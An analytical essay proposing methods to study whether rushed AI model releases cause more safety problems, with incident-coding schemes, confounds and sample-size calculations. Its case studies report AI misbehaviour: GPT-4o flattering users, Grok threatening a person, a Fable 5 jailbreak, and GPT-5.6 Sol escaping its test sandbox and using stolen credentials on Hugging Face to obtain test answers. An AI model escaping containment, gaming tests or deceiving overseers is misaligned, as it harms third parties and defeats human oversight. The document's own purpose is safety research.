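Some failures also take months to develop. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that a user's emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up over many conversations, so testers can't detect it by scoring individual answers before release. They also point out that companies' red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who may not see how a child would understand an answer. Adding a child psychologist to the team would probably help more with that problem than another month of testing.

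Longer tests can still catch some slow failures. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that as models become more capable, they start to have problems that are harder to bring out in a short period, involving memory, long tasks and "swarms" of models working together, for example. If an agent goes wrong after accumulating two weeks of memories, a three-week test might reveal it, but a one-week test probably wouldn't unless testers could simulate the memories.

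### Signs of a thin evaluation

A reader of a system card can't know what the testers missed, but can often judge whether they had a fair chance of finding it. These questions help:

1. Did testers have the version that the company released, with its final safeguards?
2. How much time did they have, in both days and staff-hours?
3. Did they use good tools, a generous computing budget and a version without safeguards? Was the score still rising when they stopped?
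4. Did the model pass nearly every task? If so, the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities.
5. Did anyone read the runs for cheating and for signs that the model knew it was in a test? The card should say how often this happened, and how the model behaved the rest of the time.
6. Which slow tests did the company leave out, and why? A small update may not need a trial with human participants, but a model with new biological abilities probably does.
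7. When the company reports that it found nothing, does it estimate how likely its testers were to find the flaw if it existed?
8. After the company fixed a problem, did the people who found it test the fix?
9. What did the company do about unclear results? Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that counts such a result as a pass is taking a risk that its card should explain.
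10. Could outside testers publish what they found, or at least disclose what the company removed?

A recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, although they can't check it.

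A long card can do badly on most of these questions. A company that tests carefully but writes little will also do badly, so the checklist partly measures openness. Comparing successive cards from the same company reduces this problem. If a company reported staff-hours for three models but left them out for the next, which it released in a hurry, the omission is more suspicious than if the company had never reported them.

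Evidence from outside the card can help too. Williams and Scurrell argue that companies design their tests to confirm that a model is ready for launch, when they should try to find as many failures as possible. A reader has more reason to suspect this if the company settled on the launch before the tests began. Windows Central reports that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o before its safety team had run the tests.

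## Counting safety problems after release

A study of hurried releases needs a record of the testing and a count of the safety problems that appeared after launch. The drug researchers could count withdrawals and black-box warnings because one agency oversees both. No agency does this for AI models worldwide, so researchers have to build their own list of problems, and their choices about what to include can easily decide the result.

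### Five kinds of safety action

The definitions below are a proposal. They should let two people who read the same evidence code it the same way.

| Safety action | Count it if | Leave it out if |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or rollback | Ordinary users lose a released version because of a safety problem, even for a few hours | The developer retires an old model on schedule |
| Restricted access | The model stays available, but some users, countries or uses lose access because of a safety problem | The limits were there at launch |
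| Emergency safeguard change | The developer changes filters, instructions or training to stop a specific danger, within 30 days of learning about it | The change is a routine improvement |
| Corrected system card | A correction makes the model look more dangerous, or less well tested, than the original card did | The correction is trivial or makes the model look safer |
| Report to a regulator | The developer files an incident report under a law or a code it has signed | The developer only briefs officials informally |

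A rollback is the closest match to a drug withdrawal. Restrictions and safeguard changes are more like a black-box warning, because people can still use the product.

Coders should count one event for each fault. If a company patches a model on Sunday and withdraws it on Monday for the same reason, they should count one withdrawal. Evidence that the reason was safety should come from a written statement by whoever acted, or from two independent reports. Coders should also note whether the developer or a government acted, since the two may disagree about what is dangerous.

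Each safety problem should be counted under the update that introduced it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew an update to it in April 2025. Counting that problem under the original launch would wrongly attribute it to the tests run before May 2024.

System cards show why the definitions have to be narrow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model with two sets of safeguards, lists two rounds of corrections in the 16 days after launch. Many were trivial, such as a switch to American spelling. One changed the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the card, but that wouldn't count as a safety problem because it made the model look safer.

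A harder case from the same list is a change Anthropic made two days after launch to a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop other frontier models. The original safeguard had made the model's answers on that subject worse, which was controversial, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The change was quick, but Anthropic didn't connect it to a danger users had run into, so it wouldn't count either. Coders should write down rulings like this one and apply them to later cases.

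Before the real work starts, two people should code the same sample separately. Suppose they read 100 reports and agree that 12 describe a safety action and 80 don't. They disagree about the other eight, and each says yes to four of those. Agreement on 92% sounds excellent, but each coder said yes to only 16 reports, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about 73% of the time. A standard measure called kappa corrects for this:

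(0.92 − 0.73) ÷ (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.70

Researchers often want at least 0.8, so these two should talk through the eight disputed reports and tighten the definitions.

### How serious was it?

The strength of the response is a poor guide to the harm, because a cautious company may withdraw a model over a fault that another would ignore. Severity therefore needs its own scale:

| Level | Known harm |
|---|---|
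| 0 | None, though someone has demonstrated a weakness |
| 1 | Harmful output reached the public, with no identified victim |
| 2 | An identified person or organisation suffered a threat, an injury, a financial loss or a break-in |
| 3 | Someone died, several people had serious injuries, or damage exceeded $10 million |
| 4 | More than 50 people died or had serious injuries, or damage exceeded $1 billion |

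The level 4 thresholds come from the definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the state's law on frontier models. The thresholds for the other levels are a judgement call, so researchers should check whether changing them changes the result.

Many AI faults will be at level 0, because researchers often find a way around a model's safeguards before any criminal uses it. These weaknesses vary widely in how much harm they could do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily someone could find the technique. Anthropic was drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others just after the US government had suspended its model over a jailbreak,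 so it had an interest in separating minor jailbreaks from major ones, but the distinction is still sensible.

Coders should not add the four scores together. If each ran from 0 to 3, a well-known trick that took no effort and worked for every kind of attack would score 9 out of 12, even if it gave users nothing they couldn't get from a search engine. Coders should check the gain in capability first and ignore the other scores if it is zero.

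### Where to look for events

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms from AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event. The database is a good place to find events, but it draws heavily on news stories, so it will miss problems that no reporter noticed.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a similar monitor that uses AI to write summaries. OECD's *Grok 4 AI Criticized for Biased and Harmful Outputs* (2025) shows the risk of relying on these summaries. The entry is about Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, but it also covers antisemitic messages from "Grok" without distinguishing between versions. The most notorious of these messages came from an earlier version, the day before Musk announced Grok 4. A researcher who copied the entry into a dataset could easily attribute the messages to the wrong release.

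Reports required by law should be better, since developers have to file them whether or not the press is interested. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes.

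But the definition is very narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. None of the four main cases below would clearly qualify.

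Researchers also can't read the reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but it will combine the incidents and remove names. This summary could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not whether they follow hurried releases. SB 53 does help by requiring developers to publish each new model's release date, and large developers to also publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't require them to publish how long the testing lasted.

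In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents covers a separate duty for providers of "high-risk" systems, who normally have 15 days to report, according to another law firm, Freshfields. Researchers who use both sets of reports should keep them separate.

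The code of practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to track, document and correct incidents, and to report them "without undue delay" (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). In November 2025, the Commission added a standard form with fields that match the code (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). If the Commission released even the dates and model names from those forms, it would probably create the best dataset available. The Commission has been able to order recalls since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and recalls would be easy to count.

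Researchers are left with what developers choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists reports on misuse and a transparency page with the number of banned accounts, appeals and law enforcement requests. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection, so the number of bans is a weak measure of harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another, but that doesn't give researchers access to it.

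### Users, headlines and candour

A popular model will have more recorded problems than an obscure one, even if the two are equally safe. The obvious correction is to divide by use:

rate = events ÷ (weekly users × weeks on the market)

In an invented example, a model with 100 million weekly users has five safety events in 50 weeks, or 0.1 per 100 million user-weeks. A second model, with 10 million weekly users, has one event in ten weeks, or 1 per 100 million user-weeks. The second model has fewer events but ten times the rate.

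Dividing the number of faults by the number of users overcorrects. A fault counts once however many people run into it, so doubling the number of users doesn't double the number of faults. The division will therefore make the biggest products look safer than they are. A researcher should report the results with and without it, and be wary of any conclusion that depends on it.

The usage figures are also rough. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in spring 2025, but that figure includes users of every model in the product. One customer may also run thousands of automated agents, so the amount of text processed is a better measure than the number of people, if a developer will disclose it.

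Time on the market needs a different correction, because companies replace models so quickly. Suppose a researcher follows 20 models for 90 days. Two have a safety action in the first 30 days, and on day 30 companies replace six of the others. Of the 12 that remain, three have a safety action by day 90. The simple rate of five in 20, or 25%, treats the six replaced models as if they had gone the full 90 days without a safety action. The corrected method multiplies the chance of getting through the first 30 days without one (18 in 20) by the chance of getting through the next 60 (9 in 12). The result is 67.5%, so the risk over 90 days is 32.5%. This method assumes that the replaced models were no riskier than the rest, which would be wrong if companies quietly replace models that are causing problems.

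Press attention depends partly on whether a model's outputs are public. Reporters could read Grok's antisemitic posts on the social network X, whereas conversations with ChatGPT are private. A researcher can reduce this bias by starting from a list of releases instead of a list of scandals. For every model on the list, coders should search the same kinds of records (release notes, status pages and model card corrections) over the same number of days.

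Differences in openness are harder to correct for, because the most open companies may look the most dangerous. A count of corrected system cards, for example, leaves out any company that never publishes one. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed that models got out of their test environments, and notes that the lack of disclosures from other developers doesn't mean it never happened to them.

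Comparing releases from the same developer helps, as it does with system cards. Relying on withdrawals and restrictions also helps, because users notice them at once. But if a company documents its hurried releases less thoroughly than its others, the hurried ones will look safer than they were, and the study could miss a real effect.

Outside testers' access can also change. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK AI Security Institute a chance to test it first, weeks after the institute had flagged unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was reacting to the finding, but the institute had less chance to find faults in the newer model before release. A shorter list of known problems therefore wouldn't show that the newer model was safer.

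### Telling a lack of time from a bad decision

For each event, coders should imagine that the company had waited another three weeks to launch, with the same staff, tests and rules for approving a launch. If the tests would have revealed the fault in that time, the cause was lack of time. If someone had already warned about the fault and the company launched anyway, the cause was poor judgement. Sometimes neither explanation fits, because nobody had planned a test that could have found the fault.

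OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. This rollback is level 1 on the severity scale.

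OpenAI didn't say how long it had tested the update, but it did describe the results. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy. The company decided that the good results outweighed the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

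A longer trial with users would probably not have helped. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so another month could have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The training had a similar weakness, because OpenAI had started to reward the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

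A few more days might have let the expert testers work out what was bothering them, but only if managers had treated their unease as a reason to wait. The main failure was the managers' judgement, and the lack of a sycophancy test made it worse. OpenAI didn't mention a rival in its account, and its remedies fit that reading, since it promised to let such concerns block a launch and to add the missing test. It also planned an extra trial phase for some updates, which would take time.

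On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him, Jewish Insider reported. This is a level 2 event because the threats concerned a particular person. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought back old instructions not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts the bot answered. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

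Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, asked whether tests before two earlier updates, on May 14 and July 4, had shown any warning signs. Replying to a different group of lawmakers, xAI's head of legal affairs called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". She said the company ran "extensive evaluations" before updates and that the underlying model hadn't changed. Jewish Insider's account of her letter includes no dates or results for those evaluations.

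If the change was unintended, it may not have been tested at all. An hour of automated questions would probably have exposed the problem, since staff noticed the behaviour the next morning. Testing the underlying model for longer would have done little about this update. A short compulsory test for every change to the bot's instructions would have been more useful.

Willison (2025) quotes Ian Bicking's argument that the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because a change of instructions doesn't push other companies' models into racism. If Bicking is right, the model's own safeguards were weak, and testers could have discovered this earlier by giving it hostile instructions. xAI would then have either skipped an obvious test or ignored its result.

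Musk announced Grok 4 the day after the posts. xAI released it without a system card, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Soon after launch, xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and returned the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's. xAI changed the instructions again, so this counts as a separate event at level 1. Even a long test that ended before July 8 couldn't have produced the surname answer, because the meme didn't exist yet, but it could have caught Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions.

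**Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026.** Anthropic and the US government both acted in this case, and the order matters:

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic | Released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| June 12 | US government | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both |
| June 12 | Anthropic | Switched both off for everyone |
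| June 26 | US government | Allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | US government | Lifted the remaining controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic | Restored public access to Fable 5 |

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, confirms that Washington imposed the restrictions over national security concerns. Most of the other details come from Anthropic. Under the definitions above, this was a withdrawal that began with a government order. It is at level 0 because nobody has reported harm from the bypass.

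Fable 5 went through a lot of testing, though some of it was hurried. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company, two governments and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. In a public contest to break similar safeguards on an older model, about 100,000 attempts produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one.

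The UK institute found a jailbreak for simple hacking questions within hours. In about two more days, it extended the technique to some multi-step tasks, but not reliably to long ones. It called its findings interim results from a "compressed testing window", and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model. The institute was short of time, since another few weeks might have shown whether the attack could work on long tasks.

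More time might also have turned up the Amazon technique, but finding it probably wouldn't have changed Anthropic's decision. The company had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks existed. It considered this one minor because every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. The government evidently took the risk more seriously, but its letter didn't explain why. The suspension came from a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, which three more weeks of testing would not have settled.

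Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had prioritized the strength and coverage of its filters "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would make them more precise later. At least in this case, launching sooner meant blocking more harmless requests, and Anthropic didn't say whether it was hurrying because of a rival.

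Recent models that clearly had a long test and still caused trouble are hard to find, but GPT-4 is an older example. Its testers reportedly had six months, but when Microsoft put an early version into its Bing search engine in February 2023, the chatbot insulted and threatened some users during long conversations. Ten days after launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. Microsoft had adapted the model for search, so it may have learned little about this version from months of work on others.

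GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest recent case. The length of its testing isn't public, but METR and US officials assessed it before its public release. It was also one of the models, along with a stronger unreleased one, that broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test of hacking skills.

According to KQED, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters to measure the models' full abilities and had confined the models to an isolated network. The network had one indirect link to the outside, a service that fetched software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached a machine with internet access. They then searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to their test, using stolen credentials among other methods. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

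More testing could have made things worse, because the test itself caused the harm and each extra run without filters would have given the models another chance to escape. OpenAI needed stronger isolation and faster monitoring. It had some reason to expect trouble: Ariel Herbert-Voss, its first security hire, told KQED that models hacking through their own infrastructure had been a focus of the job there. The break-in is a level 2 event, but it belongs on a separate list of harms from internal testing, because it would probably have happened even if OpenAI had never publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

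### Bad decisions made in a hurry

None of these cases was clearly caused by too little testing time, but they are a poor sample for judging how common such failures are. They are famous, and three are well documented mainly because the developer chose to explain itself. A company that had cut its tests short would have little reason to say so, and none of the developers' accounts gives full dates for the tests that mattered.

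A deadline can also cause a failure of judgement, as Carpenter suspected it did at the FDA. If a rival had launched that week, OpenAI's managers might have dismissed their testers' unease about GPT-4o to avoid a delay, though there is no evidence this happened. Coders should therefore record separately whether the launch date influenced the decision and whether more testing would have found the fault. Emails from the last few days before launch would be the best evidence, especially if a manager refused a request for delay because of a competitor.

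## Comparing rushed and unhurried releases fairly

Researchers want to know how many safety problems rushed models would have had on their original schedules. Nobody can observe this, so they have to use unhurried releases as a substitute. Once they have recorded testing times, release dates and safety problems, they can compare the two groups' problem rates, but the comparison is fair only if the groups are similar in other ways.

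### What else differs between the two groups

A confound is a third factor that affects both testing time and later harm, and so can create or hide a link between them. If it goes with shorter testing and more problems, it makes rushing look worse than it is. If it goes with longer testing and more problems, it makes rushing look safer. These are the main ones for AI releases:

| Confound | How it could mislead | Rushing probably looks |
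|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Companies may hurry their strongest models most, and those can do the most damage | Worse |
| Size of the step from the previous model | Small updates get short tests and bring few new faults | Safer |
| Number of users | The most popular products face the most pressure from rivals, and their users find more faults | Worse |
| Developer | A careless company tests briefly and makes other mistakes too | Worse |
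| Public scrutiny | Reporters watch close races, so more faults come to light | Worse |
| Longer tests for riskier models | The models most likely to cause trouble get the most testing | Safer |

Some of these could instead make rushing look safer than it is. For example, a secretive company might test briefly and also hide its faults.

Google has the habit described in the last row. According to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), outside groups review its most capable models, those with the largest jumps in capability. These groups had "a number of weeks" with an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they hadn't tested the cheaper Flash models at all when Google wrote the report. If Pro had later shown more problems than Flash, a careless researcher might have concluded that outside testing does no good.

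The same policy could also produce a fairer comparison. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. The May 2025 versions of Pro and Flash scored 143.0 and 142.3, a gap well within the margin of error. Pairs like this, with similar scores but different amounts of testing, are worth looking for, although the two models may still differ in their dangerous abilities and their users.

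Epoch AI's scores also help to measure how much a model improves on the previous one, which may not be clear from the model's name. By this measure, GPT-5.1 was a minor update, scoring about the same as GPT-5, while GPT-5.2 was a substantial one, scoring 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.1.

Long testing could also distort the comparison. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-business-day window that the version testers have is too different from the released one. If the longest tests tend to cover the oldest checkpoints, they will look less useful than they would be on the final model.

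Some confounders will go unmeasured, but researchers can calculate how strong one would have to be to explain the difference between rushed and unhurried releases. Suppose an unrecorded factor raises the problem rate from 5% to 15% and is present in 60% of rushed releases but only 20% of the others. Even if rushing had no effect, 11% of rushed releases would have problems, compared with 7% of the others, a rate about 1.6 times as high. To produce a threefold difference on its own, a hidden factor would have to at least triple the risk and be at least three times as common among rushed releases.

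### When pooled figures mislead

Here is an invented set of 40 releases in which testing time makes no difference at all. The table shows how many in each group later had a safety problem:

| | Short testing | Long testing |
|---|---|---|
| Major models | 2 of 5 (40%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Minor updates | 3 of 15 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| All releases | 5 of 20 (25%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Major models have a 40% problem rate and minor updates have a 20% rate, however long the company tests them. But short testing looks safer in the bottom row because most of the short tests were of minor updates. This is related to Simpson's paradox, in which the pooled data show the opposite trend from every group within them.

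The remedy is to compare major models with major models and minor updates with minor updates, then average the results using the same mix of releases for short and long testing. With equal numbers of each kind, the problem rate is 30% for both.

Pooling can also hide real harm. Suppose short testing adds ten percentage points to each rate, so that rushed major models have problems 50% of the time and rushed minor updates 30%. With the same mix of releases, the pooled rate for short testing would be 35%, the same as for long testing. A newspaper could then truthfully report that rushed releases had problems no more often than others, even though rushing had made both kinds of release more likely to have problems.

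Researchers should adjust for things settled before the company began to hurry, such as the model's capability and the developer's existing number of users, but not for anything the hurry may have changed. If hurry leaves a model with weak filters, and the weak filters lead to misuse, then comparing only models with equally weak filters would remove the effect the researchers are looking for.

### Checks from the drug studies

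Carpenter's team had to deal with confounds too. Among other things, they took account of whether a drug was the first in its class, whether an advisory committee had reviewed it, and how often the disease it treated put people in hospital. Each has a rough AI counterpart:

| Drug check | Reason for it | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| First in its class | Doctors know less about a new type of drug | The developer's first model with a major new ability, such as controlling a computer |
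| Advisory committee review | Harder cases are more likely to go to outside experts | Whether outsiders evaluated the model before release |
| Hospitalisation rate for the disease | Regulators may accept more risk when patients are very ill | The share of use in high-stakes work, such as medicine or cybersecurity |
| Comparison with approvals just after the deadline | Those reviews lasted about as long, but the pressure had passed | Models released just after a rival's scheduled event |

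The second check, adjusting for outside evaluation, could hide part of the harm from hurry, because a hurried company may cancel an outside evaluation. The FDA similarly sent fewer drugs to committees once it had deadlines. It is better to report the result both with and without this adjustment.

*Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) compares drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved in the two months after it. A standard drug approved in month 12 and one approved in month 13 had spent almost the same time under review, but only the first had helped the FDA meet its target. In comparisons of this kind, standard drugs approved just before the deadline had three to five times the rate of safety withdrawals of those approved just after it.

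This works less well for AI, because a company may hurry even more after a rival's launch, and a model released a week later could be a rushed response. The comparison would be fair only for companies that had wanted to launch before the rival, failed to, and then stopped hurrying, and outsiders would have trouble identifying them.

Two of the team's other checks are easier to copy. One was to look for the same pattern before the 1992 law, when nothing special happened in months 10 and 12 of a review and approvals around those months should have had ordinary safety records. Only two of 39 tests found a significant difference, about what chance would produce. AI researchers could move every rival's launch to a false date two months earlier and repeat their analysis. If the false launches also seemed to cause safety problems, the method would be flawed.

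The other used the 1997 deadline change. Months 11 and 12 came just before the deadline under the old rule and just after it under the new one. In nine of ten tests, drugs approved in those months had significantly more problems under the old rule. If drugs that take about a year to review were generally weaker, that weakness should have remained after the change. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that other changes between the two periods could have contributed. An AI study could look for a similar switch, such as a rival leaving a market or a developer adopting a fixed release calendar.

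The team also matched drugs on broadcast coverage of the disease and the size of the FDA's staff. The AI equivalents would be press coverage before the launch and the size of the safety team. The team also counted drug withdrawals in other countries, because the FDA might be reluctant to revisit its own decisions. A developer may be just as reluctant to restrict its own model, so researchers should look separately at restrictions imposed by governments or large customers.

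A small study can use only a few of these checks. Carpenter and colleagues were able to add terms for each drug company and each disease, hundreds in all. By a common rule of thumb, such an analysis needs about ten problem cases for every factor it includes. A study of 34 releases with a 35% problem rate would have 12 cases, enough to adjust for one factor.

With so few cases, one group may have no problems at all. The odds ratio is then infinite or undefined, and ordinary software may give meaningless estimates. In the drug data, for example, no priority drug approved in its first four months was later withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues used statistical methods designed for rare events, and an AI study would probably need them too.

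### Comparing a developer with itself

Comparing OpenAI's rushed releases only with its other releases controls for lasting differences between companies, such as general attitude to risk or openness about faults. This is probably the best design available to an outsider, but it assumes that nothing else about the company changed when its testing windows did.

That could easily be false. A company may shorten its tests in the same year that it automates them, loses senior safety staff or starts selling agents. Its rules may change too, and not always openly. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' safety policies. One developer announced that it would now issue risk reports every three to six months, but didn't mention that it had dropped a rule tying new assessments to growth in a model's computing power. Another had said it would not release a high-risk model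 externally, but later allowed release with sufficient safeguards. If a company loosened its rules in the same month it began to hurry, researchers would have trouble separating the effects of the two changes.

The safest approach is to compare each rushed release with the same company's nearest unhurried one, but this leaves very few cases. Epoch AI's table lists 10 launches from OpenAI in 2025, 6 from Anthropic and 12 from Google, if a company's same-day releases count as one launch.

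Researchers can combine data from several developers by giving each developer its own baseline problem rate. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave each model family, such as Meta's Llama, its own baseline. Llama models had high rates of safety violations even at 70 billion parameters, which suggests that family mattered more than size. In a study of rushed releases, separate baselines would keep one careless developer from making short tests look dangerous in general.

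A different version of this design compares parts of a single release. Suppose a company cuts its hacking tests from four weeks to one but finishes its biology tests as planned. If releases like this later have unusually many hacking problems and an ordinary number of biology problems, the developer's character and the total number of users can't easily explain the difference. The comparison would mislead if the company cut the hacking tests because it expected little trouble there. A sensible manager might do that, and the harm from cutting would then look smaller than it would be elsewhere.

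### When a rival launches without warning

A rival's surprise launch could provide an even stronger test. Companies can rush a model because it seems safe, but they don't control when a rival surprises them. Researchers could therefore compare models whose last weeks of testing coincided with a surprise launch to models whose last weeks did not. Economists call this kind of outside push an instrumental variable.

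Suppose the first group averages ten days of testing and has a 30% problem rate, while the second averages 15 days and has 25%. The estimated effect of each lost day is

(30% − 25%) ÷ (15 − 10) = 1 percentage point

The calculation assumes that the surprise shortens testing, that its timing is unrelated to how safe the company's own model is, and that it affects later problems only through the lost testing time.

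The last assumption is the weakest. A rival's launch may take away users, and fewer users would find fewer faults. It may also distract the launch team, draw reporters to the whole industry, or lead the company to switch on an unfinished feature. The extra problems would then come from competition but not from shorter testing.

The assumption about timing fails if a company knew about its rival's launch in advance. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both came out on February 5, 2026, according to Epoch AI's table. Neither company could have cut weeks of testing in response to a launch on the same day, but either might have heard about the other's plans earlier. The relevant date is when a company learned of its rival's launch, which only internal records would show.

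If surprises barely change testing time, the result is almost worthless. In the example, if the two groups' testing times had differed by half a day instead of five days, the same gap in problem rates would imply ten percentage points per lost day. A small chance variation in the problem rate would then produce a very large estimate. Some companies might also respond to a strong rival by delaying their own model to improve it, which would lengthen testing.

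Researchers should include every model that was in testing when the surprise came, even if the company later postponed or cancelled it. Otherwise they would study only the hurried models that passed their early tests. Cancelled models are never released and can't harm users that way, so the results are worth reporting both with and without them.

Planned dates can also help separate the effect of moving a release from the effect of the season. Cohen and colleagues grouped drugs both by the month their reviews were due to end and by the month regulators approved them. An AI study could do the same with planned and actual release dates. If models that companies had always planned to release in a crowded month did well, but models moved into that month did badly, the move would be a more likely cause of the bad results than the season.

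Even a good natural experiment is less reliable than random assignment. A developer could randomly give some minor updates one week of testing and others three, with the same rules for stopping a dangerous release. That would balance confounds on average, including those nobody had thought of. But the company would have to agree to test some updates for less time than it could, and the results might not apply to major models.

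### How many releases the study would need

A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number of releases needed in each is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²

Here *a* and *b* are the problem rates in the two groups, and *p* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power.

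If 15% of rushed releases and 5% of others have a serious problem, as in the corrected drug figures, the study needs about 280 releases, split evenly between the two groups. If milder problems also count and the rates are 60% and 40%, it needs about 194, split the same way.

In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta released 43 models in 2025, in 34 separate launches. At that pace, collecting 280 launches would take more than eight years, and collecting 194 would take nearly six. By then, AI testing would probably have changed so much that the early cases would be of little use for understanding the later ones.

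How long the larger study would take depends heavily on what counts as a release. For one of its analyses, Epoch AI counts only mainline numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and excludes minor variants. That rule might leave about 15 releases a year, in which case the larger study would take almost 19 years. A broader count would shorten it. According to a summary from Fudan University, Stanford University's annual AI Index survey listed 95 notable models for 2025. But many of those models were not competing at the frontier. The number was also lower than the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

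These figures also assume that companies rush half of their releases. If they rush only a fifth, the study with rates of 60% and 40% needs about 300 releases in all instead of 194. A surprise-launch study would need even more. If only half of the surprised companies shorten their tests, the difference between the groups halves and the study needs about four times as many releases.

A study of a single year's 34 launches, split evenly between rushed and unhurried, could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 46 percentage points, such as 73% against 27%. A finding of "no significant difference" in a smaller study would therefore be very weak evidence about whether rushing is safe.

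### Measuring more than yes or no

The quickest way to shrink the study is to measure how badly each model behaves, instead of only whether it had a problem. For a graded score, the number needed in each group is about

15.7 ÷ d²

where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Hill and Stein found a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between protein structures with high and low potential. A gap that large between rushed and unhurried models would require only about 32 releases in each group, or roughly two years of launches. A gap of 0.5 would require 63.

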